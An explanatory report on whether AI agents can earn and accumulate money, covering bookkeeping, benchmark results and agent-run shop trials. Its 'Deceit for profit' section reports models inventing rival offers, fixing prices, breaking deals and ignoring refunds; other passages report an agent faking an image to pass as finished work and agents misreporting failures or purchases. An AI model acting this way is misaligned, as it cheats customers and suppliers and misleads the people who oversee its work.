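The agent improved from 60% to 80%. The new model accounts for 15 of those 20 points, and the memory accounts for the other five, which the owner would lose if someone wiped the memory today. By Asawa and colleagues' measure, the gain from memory is (80 − 75)/(100 − 75), or 20%. It is also 20% for the old model, so the memory closes the same share of the remaining gap for both.

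She could also give the new model the notes of a different shop, as Qin and colleagues did with unrelated lessons. If it then solved 78%, three of the five points would come from advice that any shop could use, and two from knowledge specific to this shop. With 200 problems, a five-point difference could easily be due to chance. She would need more than 500 to be reasonably confident that the difference was real, or somewhat fewer if she compared the results problem by problem.

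Some of the problems should involve facts that have changed, such as a supplier's new terms, to show whether the agent still relies on old notes. If the developer had also trained the model on the shop's data, she would have to compare the original and updated weights, both with an empty memory, and retest ordinary skills such as bookkeeping to check for forgetting. She would also have to repeat the whole comparison later. If the memory still added five points on day 200, the agent would have kept what it learned in its first 100 days but learned nothing more that was useful in the next 100.

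## What it means for an agent to accumulate value

A memory that helps an agent solve five more problems in every hundred is worth money only if somebody pays for the solutions. An agent can produce value, get paid for it, keep what is left after costs, and use that to earn more. It can also stop after any of these steps. If it fixes a bug in a free program that thousands of people use, it produces a lot of value but earns nothing. If a client pays $200 for the fix but the agent cost $250 to run, it has income but no surplus. If the agent cost $50 to run, there is a surplus of $150, which would normally go to the owner. If the owner leaves that $150 unused in an account, the agent will earn no more next month than this month.

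Money can also arrive without any useful work, through luck or fraud, or because somebody makes the agent a present.

### The account

One line of bookkeeping keeps these things apart:

*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ + *E*ₜ − *C*ₜ − *W*ₜ

The agent holds *H*ₜ at the start of period *t*. During the period it earns *E*ₜ, its full running cost is *C*ₜ, and its owner withdraws *W*ₜ. Suppose the phone-case shop starts March with $5,000, makes $900 on its sales after paying for the cases, and spends $400 on the model, the website and human checking. The company withdraws $300, so the shop starts April with $5,200. Money put in by the owner and gifts from strangers both count as negative withdrawals rather than earnings. Otherwise anyone could make an agent look profitable by adding money to its account.

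To accumulate value, an agent has to meet three conditions. First, it needs a surplus, so *E* has to exceed *C* over a period fixed in advance. Second, it has to control that surplus, meaning it decides how to use the money and nobody overrules it or empties the account in the meantime. Third, the surplus has to make its later earnings higher than they would otherwise have been.

The last condition is easy to miss because a growing balance looks like success. Suppose the shop has a surplus of $500 a month and the company withdraws nothing. If the money sits idle, the shop holds $11,000 after a year and still makes $500 a month. If the agent invests the money in stock that returns 2% a month, the shop holds about $11,700 and its monthly surplus has risen to $634. After five years, the surplus would be $1,640 a month instead of $500, though limited demand would stop a real phone-case shop from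 growing for that long. The rise also has to come from the investment. If the surplus grew because the owner switched to a cheaper model, the agent has accumulated nothing. Telling these causes apart requires the same kind of comparison as the test of memory on day 100.

Control comes in degrees. An agent may choose every purchase for a year and then lose the whole account on the last day. A usable measure is what share of the surplus the agent can spend without approval, and for how long. Control does not require legal title, since a manager can control money that belongs to someone else.

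### Skill, reputation and customers

Like money, skill, reputation and a list of customers can raise later earnings. They don't appear in *H*, but one can value each by the extra surplus it brings. If the five points from the agent's memory carried over to paid jobs at $200 each, the memory would be worth $10 per job. If the shop spends $8 on advertising to win a new customer, 500 regulars who each buy once a year save it $4,000 a year. Good reviews let a seller win more jobs or charge more for them.

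A shop whose owner takes every dollar of surplus could still accumulate notes, reviews and customers. But the agent probably doesn't control these assets. The company can delete the agent's notes or copy them to a second agent, and the website that hosts the reviews can close the account. The assets can also shrink on their own as notes go out of date and customers leave. After a run of late deliveries, a shop may be worse off than a new one with no reviews.

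### From index funds to Truth Terminal

An index fund buys the shares on a published list. Suppose one holds $1 million and receives 2% a year in dividends. If it pays $1,000 in costs and buys more shares with the remaining $19,000, next year's dividends will be higher because of this year's surplus. The fund fails only the condition of control, since a fixed rule chooses the shares and investors can take their money out, but it wouldn't be considered a new tier of agent. An AI agent with $1 million could put it all into such a fund and live on the dividends, so the surplus that matters is the part above what the same money would have earned in an index fund.

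A fixed-rule trading program might beat the index for years, reinvest its gains, and run with as little supervision as an AI agent. By these measures it does about as well as an AI agent could, though it still can't cope with unforeseen events. Accumulation is therefore new evidence about an agent only when combined with the ability to work alone, including when something unforeseen happens.

Truth Terminal is the best-known case of a chatbot with a fortune. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand who released the bot on the social network X to post shocking things, according to Helm's *It’s AI! It’s Crypto—It’s Crypto Meets AI!*. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen asked the bot about its goals and financial needs, then sent it a one-time grant of $50,000 in Bitcoin. The bot also kept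 posting about a joke religion based on an old, obscene internet meme. According to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*, cryptocurrency enthusiasts launched a token named after the religion, GOAT, persuaded the bot to share a wallet address and sent it nearly two million tokens. IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia of cryptocurrency, valued that holding at more than $832,000 after the price rose.

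In the account above, the Bitcoin and the tokens don't count towards a surplus because they were gifts. The rise in price is harder to classify. The bot's posts drew attention to the token, so it arguably earned part of the gain, as a celebrity shareholder might by praising the company. But a large holder would get less than the market price by selling. When the bot's managers sold some of another token, Fartcoin, in January 2025, they made the buyer promise not to resell in a way that would affect the price, as ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports.

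The bot fails most clearly on control, since Ayrey approved its posts and managed its wallet. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, existing law treated the tokens as his personal property, and he set up a foundation to manage them. Part of the money from the Fartcoin sale went into more GOAT, which pays off only if its price rises again. ChainCatcher adds that the foundation can afford to hire staff and buy computing equipment. Such spending might raise later earnings. The people around the bot describe the foundation as a temporary step toward making the bot an autonomous entity, but so far they decide what to buy.

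Suppose agents do all the work in a company, and its human owners take the profit each year. Then *W* equals *E* − *C*, so *H* never grows. If the owners leave some profit in the business, the company accumulates value, but the agents are still an expense in its accounts. The agents would meet the second condition only if the owners let them decide how to spend that profit.

### Break-even in paid work

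The surplus is the condition on which there is most evidence, because plenty of people have tested whether agents can do work that somebody pays for. Suppose clients offer $200 per job and pay only for work they accept. Each attempt costs the agent $15 in computing, and its owner pays a person $50 to check the result. If clients accept a share *p* of the attempts, the average surplus per attempt is

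200*p* − 15 − 50

and the agent breaks even when *p* = 65/200, or 32.5%. If nobody checks, it breaks even at 15/200, or 7.5%.

| Costs per attempt | Break-even acceptance |
|---|---|
| $15 computing, $50 checking | 32.5% |
| $15 computing, $25 checking | 20% |
| $1.15 computing, $50 checking | 25.6% |
| $15 computing, no checking | 7.5% |
| $1.15 computing, no checking | 0.6% |

The $1.15 rows assume that prices fall for a year at the rate Epoch AI reported in September 2026, a factor of 13. Cheaper computing helps a checked agent only a little, far less than it helps an unchecked one. Unlimited retries make a job more likely to succeed eventually, but they don't change the break-even point, because each try costs another $65 and is no more likely to succeed than the last.

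If the owner stops checking, the client finds the bad work instead and may demand a refund, leave a poor review or never come back. If each rejected job costs the owner *L* in this way, an unchecked agent breaks even at a success rate of (15 + *L*)/(200 + *L*). For *L* = $200 that is 54%, compared with 32.5% for an agent with a checker who catches everything. Dropping the checks makes it harder to break even when a rejection costs more than about $74. The checks are worth dropping where rejections cost little or where the agent hardly ever fails, but in most paid work a new agent has yet to show that it is that reliable.

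A firm can use the same calculation to decide whether to try an agent before paying an expert. If the expert costs $200 and takes over whenever the agent fails, the firm saves money when the agent succeeds more than 32.5% of the time.

### Freelance projects, judged by hand

The $200 in the example is also the median price in the Remote Labor Index, the closest thing to a measure of *p* for general freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each project comes with the brief, the input files, a paid professional's finished work, and the time and price the professional reported. The median project took 11.5 hours.

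An agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Common faults were empty files, drawings made of childlike shapes, and videos that were far too short, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

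Scores have risen quickly since. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from July 2026, obtained with better scaffolds and larger budgets. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original $30 limit. The last column shows the automation rate multiplied by $200.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Spending limit per project | Average income from a $200 project |
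|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $5.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $12.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $16.70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $31.60 |

(Some reports give Fable 5 16.1%. As The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains, that figure covers 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers had finished.)

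At the costs in the earlier example, Fable 5 would make about $17 per attempt without checking and lose $33 with checking. Real costs were probably higher than $15. Most runs stayed under their limits, but to break even at the median price, Fable 5 would have to keep its average cost below $31.60 per project, about a fifth of its limit. Some projects pay far more, and at the mean price of $633 it could spend $100 per project and break even. But the projects that agents can do may pay less than the mean. Manus completed six projects worth $1,720 in total, or an average of $287 each, less than half the overall mean.

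The leaderboard stops at Fable 5, and Anthropic has released two newer versions since. If the rate keeps multiplying as it did between the launch and July, the best agents may be near 32.5% now or soon, but nobody has published scores to confirm this.

The human judges took 11.4 minutes each on average, so three judges at $60 an hour would cost about $34. They also had a professional's version to compare with, which an owner wouldn't have. The tests also bear on whether a machine could do the checking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. It then passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, while people passed 8.3%. Even if the AI judge passed every piece that people passed, more than half of the work it passed would have failed with a client. For GPT-5.5, the share is about two-thirds.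 GPT-5.5 had also used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture looked good, and a checker could find the problem only by opening the 3D model, which was crude and malformed. A $50 check might well catch this.

### Professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval gives a much more favorable picture of agents than the Remote Labor Index, on which GPT-5.2 scored 2.5%. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) walks through some of the 1,320 tasks and discusses the 70.9% win rate against professionals that GPT-5.2 reached in December 2025.

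Both tests compare a model's work with a professional's, so the gap comes mostly from the choice of tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, which suits language models. Freelance projects more often require a program for 3D design or video and the ability to judge how the result looks. Any agent looking for income would therefore do better to write reports than to design rings.

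GDPval has several successors, including GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI benchmark with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra while producing 22% fewer tokens. An owner can't tell from a gain in points how many projects a client would accept.

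The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA v2, in which agents can take up to 250 turns per task. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, human experts' work rates about 1,000 on the benchmark's Elo scale (a rating system borrowed from chess), and three AI models take turns as judge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would win roughly 44% of comparisons between the two. The newer model may be worse at this kind of work, but the judges may also explain part of the gap, given how badly the AI judge did on freelance projects.

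For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) picked only fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12%.

The most useful recent test for an employer is a small one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models the research group's regular work and graded the results as if a colleague had produced them. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work at that level. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. A report with that error would not be worth 65% of a correct one to a client. But the group had dropped one task from the test, making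 basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the group now partly automates that step. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for an employee.

### When many agents can do the same job

Suppose agents improve until clients accept half their work, and each attempt still costs $65, including checking. An accepted job then costs $130 to produce and sells for $200. That surplus won't last if anyone can rent the same model, because another agent's owner can offer the job for $190, and owners can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $130. If clients come to accept 90% of the work and it needs no checking, the cost of an accepted job falls to about $17, and the price will tend to fall too.

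The Remote Labor Index has a measure for each end of this process. "Dollars earned" counts the full human price of every project an agent completes. "Autoflation" is the percentage fall in the cost of buying all the projects when clients use the cheapest acceptable supplier for each. If two projects cost $200 each and an agent could do one of them for $15, it would have earned $200 by the first measure. By the second, the total cost would fall 46%, from $400 to $215, and clients would get the whole gain. The first measure would be more accurate if only one agent could do the work, and the second if thousands could.

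An agent keeps a surplus in such a market only if it has something the others lack. If most agents succeed half the time and the price has settled at $130, one that succeeds 80% of the time spends $81 per accepted job and makes $49. The extra 30 percentage points would have to come from something its rivals can't buy, such as experience with particular clients. Accumulating skill and reputation therefore matters even to someone who only cares about money. Lower prices may also increase demand for the work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours on AI-related freelance projects, though pay per hour may not be higher.

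### The cost of long tasks

Longer jobs usually pay more, and the time horizon of the best agents has been growing fast. In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* asked whether the cost of those long tasks was growing as fast or faster. Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours the task would take a person. This hourly cost stays the same if horizons and costs both triple each year, but if costs grow faster than horizons, the record-setting agents are becoming less competitive with people.

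METR published a chart of how each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, grows with spending. Ord identified two points on each curve: the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point", which he defined as where a 10% increase in cost extends the horizon by only 1%. A human engineer on the chart cost $120 an hour. The models cost less at their sweet spots, from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, but far more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage.

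A 45-minute task would cost about $10 with GPT-5 and pay $90 at the engineer's rate, so even without a checker, the agent has to succeed 11% of the time to break even. A two-hour task costs $240 and pays $240, so the agent would have to succeed every time, but it fails about half the time at that length.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He acknowledged that he had data on few models, that the correlation was weak, and that the OpenAI prices were estimates that may have been several times too high.

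In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, a reader cites OpenAI's view that the value of the work is also rising exponentially, in which case the spending could pay for itself. That may be true of a drug discovery. But the value of an agent's freelance work is what a client would otherwise pay a person, and Ord's comparison already includes that amount.

*Agent economics*, a forum post whose author later revised the model after a comment from Ord, combines the cost question with Ord's constant failure rate. In a simple version, an attempt at a task of *t* human hours costs *ct* and succeeds with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the horizon. Each success therefore costs *ct* × 2^(*t*/*h*), while a person costs *wt*. The agent is cheaper as long as

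*t* < *h* × log₂(*w*/*c*)

With *w* at $120 and *c* at $13, the limit is 3.2 horizons. Halving the agent's price adds only one more horizon, but doubling the horizon *h* doubles the limit, so the post concludes that cheaper computing can't shift the boundary much. That seems too strong for current agents, because with a horizon of 27 hours, a 13-fold fall in price would add 100 hours to the limit. A better objection to long jobs is that an agent at 3.2 horizons fails 89% of the time, and someone has to notice each failure. The formula also assumes that success falls steadily with job length. On the Remote Labor Index it didn't fall at all, and the Center for AI Safety stopped trying to fit time horizons to the data.

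Agents have become cheaper to run since then. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the cost per task on a broad set of benchmarks as $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and $4.00 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced it in November and scored five points higher. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost. Ord asks about the longest tasks that the best agents can do at any given time, which can still be expensive, so these lower prices don't refute him. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions a single run on a coding benchmark that took 19 days and cost $2,600. If half of such runs failed, each success would cost $5,200, not including the cost of checking it.

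Together, the two trends suggest that a new kind of long task is too expensive for agents at first but soon becomes affordable. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a task that now costs ten times too much would be worth attempting in about 11 months. It would become worth attempting for all other agents at the same time, which would make it harder for any one agent to earn a surplus.

### Why a high score is not income

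In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, and they expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. They note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do everything a digital profession requires.

Much of the work missing from the Remote Labor Index is work a freelancer must do to get paid. Every project in the index comes with a complete brief and all the files. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or belonging to a team, and those whose results take time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. A freelancer has to find the client, agree on a price, work out what the client wants, and sometimes chase the payment. If an agent spends $20 on proposals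 and advertising for each attempt, its break-even acceptance rate with checking rises from 32.5% to 42.5%.

Benchmarks also carry no penalty for failure. On Upwork, clients can look at a freelancer's record before hiring. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had, on average, completed 89 jobs and earned $23,364 there. An agent that opened a new account and succeeded at Fable 5's rate would satisfy the client on about 16 of its first 100 jobs. Unless it learned to turn down jobs it couldn't do, it would soon have trouble getting hired.

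## Trials of agents that run businesses

Unlike freelancing job by job, running a business means deciding what to sell, finding customers and living with the results for months. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now heads AI at Microsoft, proposed testing AI on this kind of work by challenging it to turn $100,000 into $1 million, a test that Morris and colleagues discuss. Fortune (2023) quotes his complaint that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, "doesn't tell us anything about what the system can do". Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* describes a version of his "modern Turing test" in which the AI looks for an opening in online retail, designs a product and finds a manufacturer, all with little human help. Suleyman expected AI to create and sell products by itself within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind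 founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*.

A single pass would be impressive, but it could be luck. An agent that only makes fair bets has at best a 10% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million before it goes broke, because fair bets don't make money on average. Five passes in a row would be much better evidence, since such an agent would manage that about once in 100,000 tries. A pass also wouldn't show that the business could last. Failing would show even less, since very few people could multiply $100,000 by ten in a few months either.

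In January 2026 Suleyman restated the test, this time requiring the agent to make its money legally (Agarwal 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). Agents' behaviour in a simulated business suggests that the condition was needed.

### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built a smaller, scored test called Vending-Bench 2. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them, orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some deliveries come late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Epoch AI explains that the score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to the Japanese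 technology site TechFeed.

When Andon Labs began building the first version in late 2024, models got stuck in loops and showed no sign of long-term planning. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to report a supposed hack of its bank account to the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline on that version.

Scores have kept rising on the harder second version. Futurism gives the February 2026 result for Gemini 3 Pro, and the website Claude World gives the exact figure for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column compares each score with $63,000, Andon Labs's estimate of what a strong human strategy could make in the year.

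| Model | Leaderboard date | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | just under $5,500 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,017 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | 18% |

Opus 5 led at the end of July, and several stronger models have come out since. Its score is 22 times its starting money, which would easily pass Suleyman's test if only the percentage gain mattered. But multiplying $500 is far easier than multiplying $100,000, since selling a few extra snacks a day makes a large difference to a tiny business. The human figure also calls for some caution, because it's an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not the average of people who tried.

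Opus 5's record $11,182 comes from the single-player test, but several reports, including TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), present it as a result from Vending-Bench Arena. In Arena, models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the 24 July Arena round with about $7,400, while Opus 5 made about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200. TechRepublic also says that GPT-5.6 Sol won, which would be impossible if Opus 5 had finished with the highest balance.

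So Opus 5 made its record sum without any AI rivals to collude with, and when it did have rivals, it came second.

### Deceit for profit

The Arena exposed behaviour that a bank balance doesn't show. Opus 5 made up rival offers when it negotiated with suppliers. It also proposed or joined agreements to coordinate prices. It then broke 11 truces across all the runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. It once recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed that the rivals divide up the products or set minimum prices.

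Customers also did badly. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails to save money and tokens, because nothing clearly penalised this. The agents could report misconduct to a management address, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody stepped in.

If the two models faced similar complaints, withholding refunds saved Opus 5 about $108 per run, or 1.5% of a $7,000 balance. The lies to suppliers may have been worth more. Claude World describes how Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut from one supplier after telling it that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. Opus 4.6 had bought from others too, and it placed only one more order there.

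A real business could lose much more from these tricks than it gained. Customers can dispute a card payment or leave a bad review, and suppliers can tell each other about their dealings with the business. The simulation ends after a year and scores agents only on money, so an agent has no reason to protect its reputation for a second year.

Other models' results show that lying wasn't necessary to win. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The article relays a post by Sam Altman, who had an obvious interest in the comparison as head of OpenAI, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. GPT-5.6 Sol won in July despite paying far more refunds than Opus 5. Its tactics weren't entirely clean either, since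 it suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than its predecessors and that testers found none of their deceptive or power-seeking conduct. It also earned less. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described such conduct in a stronger model, Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Honesty may well have reduced Opus 4.8's earnings, but the models differ in too many ways for a lower score to prove it.

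The instruction probably affects the models' conduct as well. Andon Labs told each Arena model to make more money than the others. TechRepublic argues that companies should set explicit limits on any such goal, including a ban on false claims to suppliers, and cites a separate test in which telling models not to coerce anyone reduced their worst behaviour. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had the same instruction and treated their customers very differently, so that goal doesn't produce the same conduct in every model. Researchers could test the effect directly by running Opus 5 through the same simulated year with and without a rule against lying, then comparing its conduct and balance.

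### The shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the same kind of business with real goods. They put Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

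Claudius lost money through mistakes that a human shopkeeper would be unlikely to make. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero, although employees could take one for free from the fridge next to it. When someone pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius said it would drop its discount codes, then brought them back within days.

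In the oddest episode, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never worked out the cause.

In the second phase, later that year, the partners moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. They gave it software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing prices, and a view of what each item had cost. They also added two agents: Seymour Cash, the chief executive, and Clothius, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

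The model, the tools and the organisation all changed, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and it approved customers' requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also made an arithmetic error in one message, giving the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. It ran on the same model as Claudius, so it shared many of the same weaknesses.

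Clothius did better, and many of its products made a decent profit. An AI was therefore designing and selling products by the end of 2025, roughly when Suleyman predicted, though people still had to help with purchases and deliveries.

Claudius remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. It offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Its profits were also partly due to customers growing bored with asking for discounts. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent in their newsroom, the reporters talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

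By June 2026 the office machine was doing so well that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said he doubted people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In the simulation, by contrast, the best agent made only 18% of the human estimate. The simulated market apparently leaves much more room for a better strategy than an office, where the fixed number of customers would soon limit what even a skilled human could sell.

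Lichtenberg also describes a trial that went less smoothly, in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent refused to buy firearms and wasn't fooled by a forged letter from the hotel. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything in a rush on the last night. According to Petersson, the agent does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

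### Agents that traded for staff

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining, one of the skills needed to run a shop, almost in isolation. In short interviews, 69 employees told Claude which belongings they would sell, what they wanted to buy and how much they would pay. Each then got an agent with a $100 budget. For a week in December 2025, the agents advertised items and haggled over them on Slack without asking the employees to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

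Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In the version that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In two others, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, or around 13% of the average price of about $20, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The same buyer got a broken folding bicycle for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

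The employees didn't notice a difference between the two models. They rated the models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't significantly change its prices.

The agents did this part of the job well, but employees supplied the goods, money and willing buyers, and kept whatever the agents gained. The advantage of a better model would shrink if everyone could rent it. Opus agents' sales averaged $24.18 when the buyer was a Haiku agent and $18.63 when the buyer was another Opus agent.

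### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a physical shop in San Francisco's expensive Cow Hollow district in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist (2026), and was told to make a profit.

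Luna chose the products, from candles and board games to books about AI, and helped decide nearly everything else. It found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and picked two. It made mistakes from the start. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, and NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that the shop stayed closed for three days. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale.

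*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a lateness policy but later failed to recall it, and acted only after someone reminded it of the rules. This is a serious case of the memory problem seen in the phone-case shop, since a written procedure is useless to an agent that doesn't look it up.

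The German retail news site etailment reported that after about five months, a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 budget remained. Revenue was around $20,000, and the AI had cost about $20,000, which Andon Labs has to pay to Anthropic. It's unclear from these figures whether the budget also covers rent and wages.

Five months' rent is $37,500. Two full-time employees at an assumed $20 an hour would cost about $35,000. The AI brings the total to $92,500, before any stock. The budget fell by almost $40,000, so even if all the revenue went back into it, Luna spent less than $60,000 from it. Rent and wages together would exceed that. Either of them plus the AI would leave at most $5,000 for the stock, the painters and the shelves, which is implausibly little. The budget can therefore have covered at most one of the three large costs.

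The likeliest is the rent. Luna told Sherwood News that the profit on its goods was supposed to cover rent and operating costs, while Andon Labs employs the staff itself and gets the bill for the AI. A full account of the shop, whoever paid, would look something like this:

| Item | Five months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20,000 | Reported |
| Cost of goods sold | −$10,000 | Assumed to be half of revenue |
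| Rent | −$37,500 | Reported monthly rent |
| Wages | −$35,000 | Two full-time employees at an assumed $20 an hour |
| AI | −$20,000 | Reported |
| Result | −$82,500 | |

On these assumptions, the shop lost about twice as much as its budget fell. It earned $10,000 after paying for its goods and cost $92,500 to run, using the same bookkeeping as for the phone-case shop. The true loss was probably larger, because the table leaves out the painters, the furniture, payroll taxes and the time Andon Labs' staff spent on the shop.

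The AI cost as much as the shop took in, but even if it had been free, the shop would have lost $62,500. To break even with the costs in the table, the shop would need sales of $37,000 a month, or about $1,230 a day. It took in about $130 a day.

Luna estimated a much lower break-even point, about $500 a day in sales, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. If half of each sale is profit, that yields $7,500 a month, which exactly covers the rent but leaves nothing for wages or AI. The three-year lease alone will cost $270,000, so the $100,000 could never have covered it unless the shop made a substantial profit.

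### The café, Pion and the online businesses

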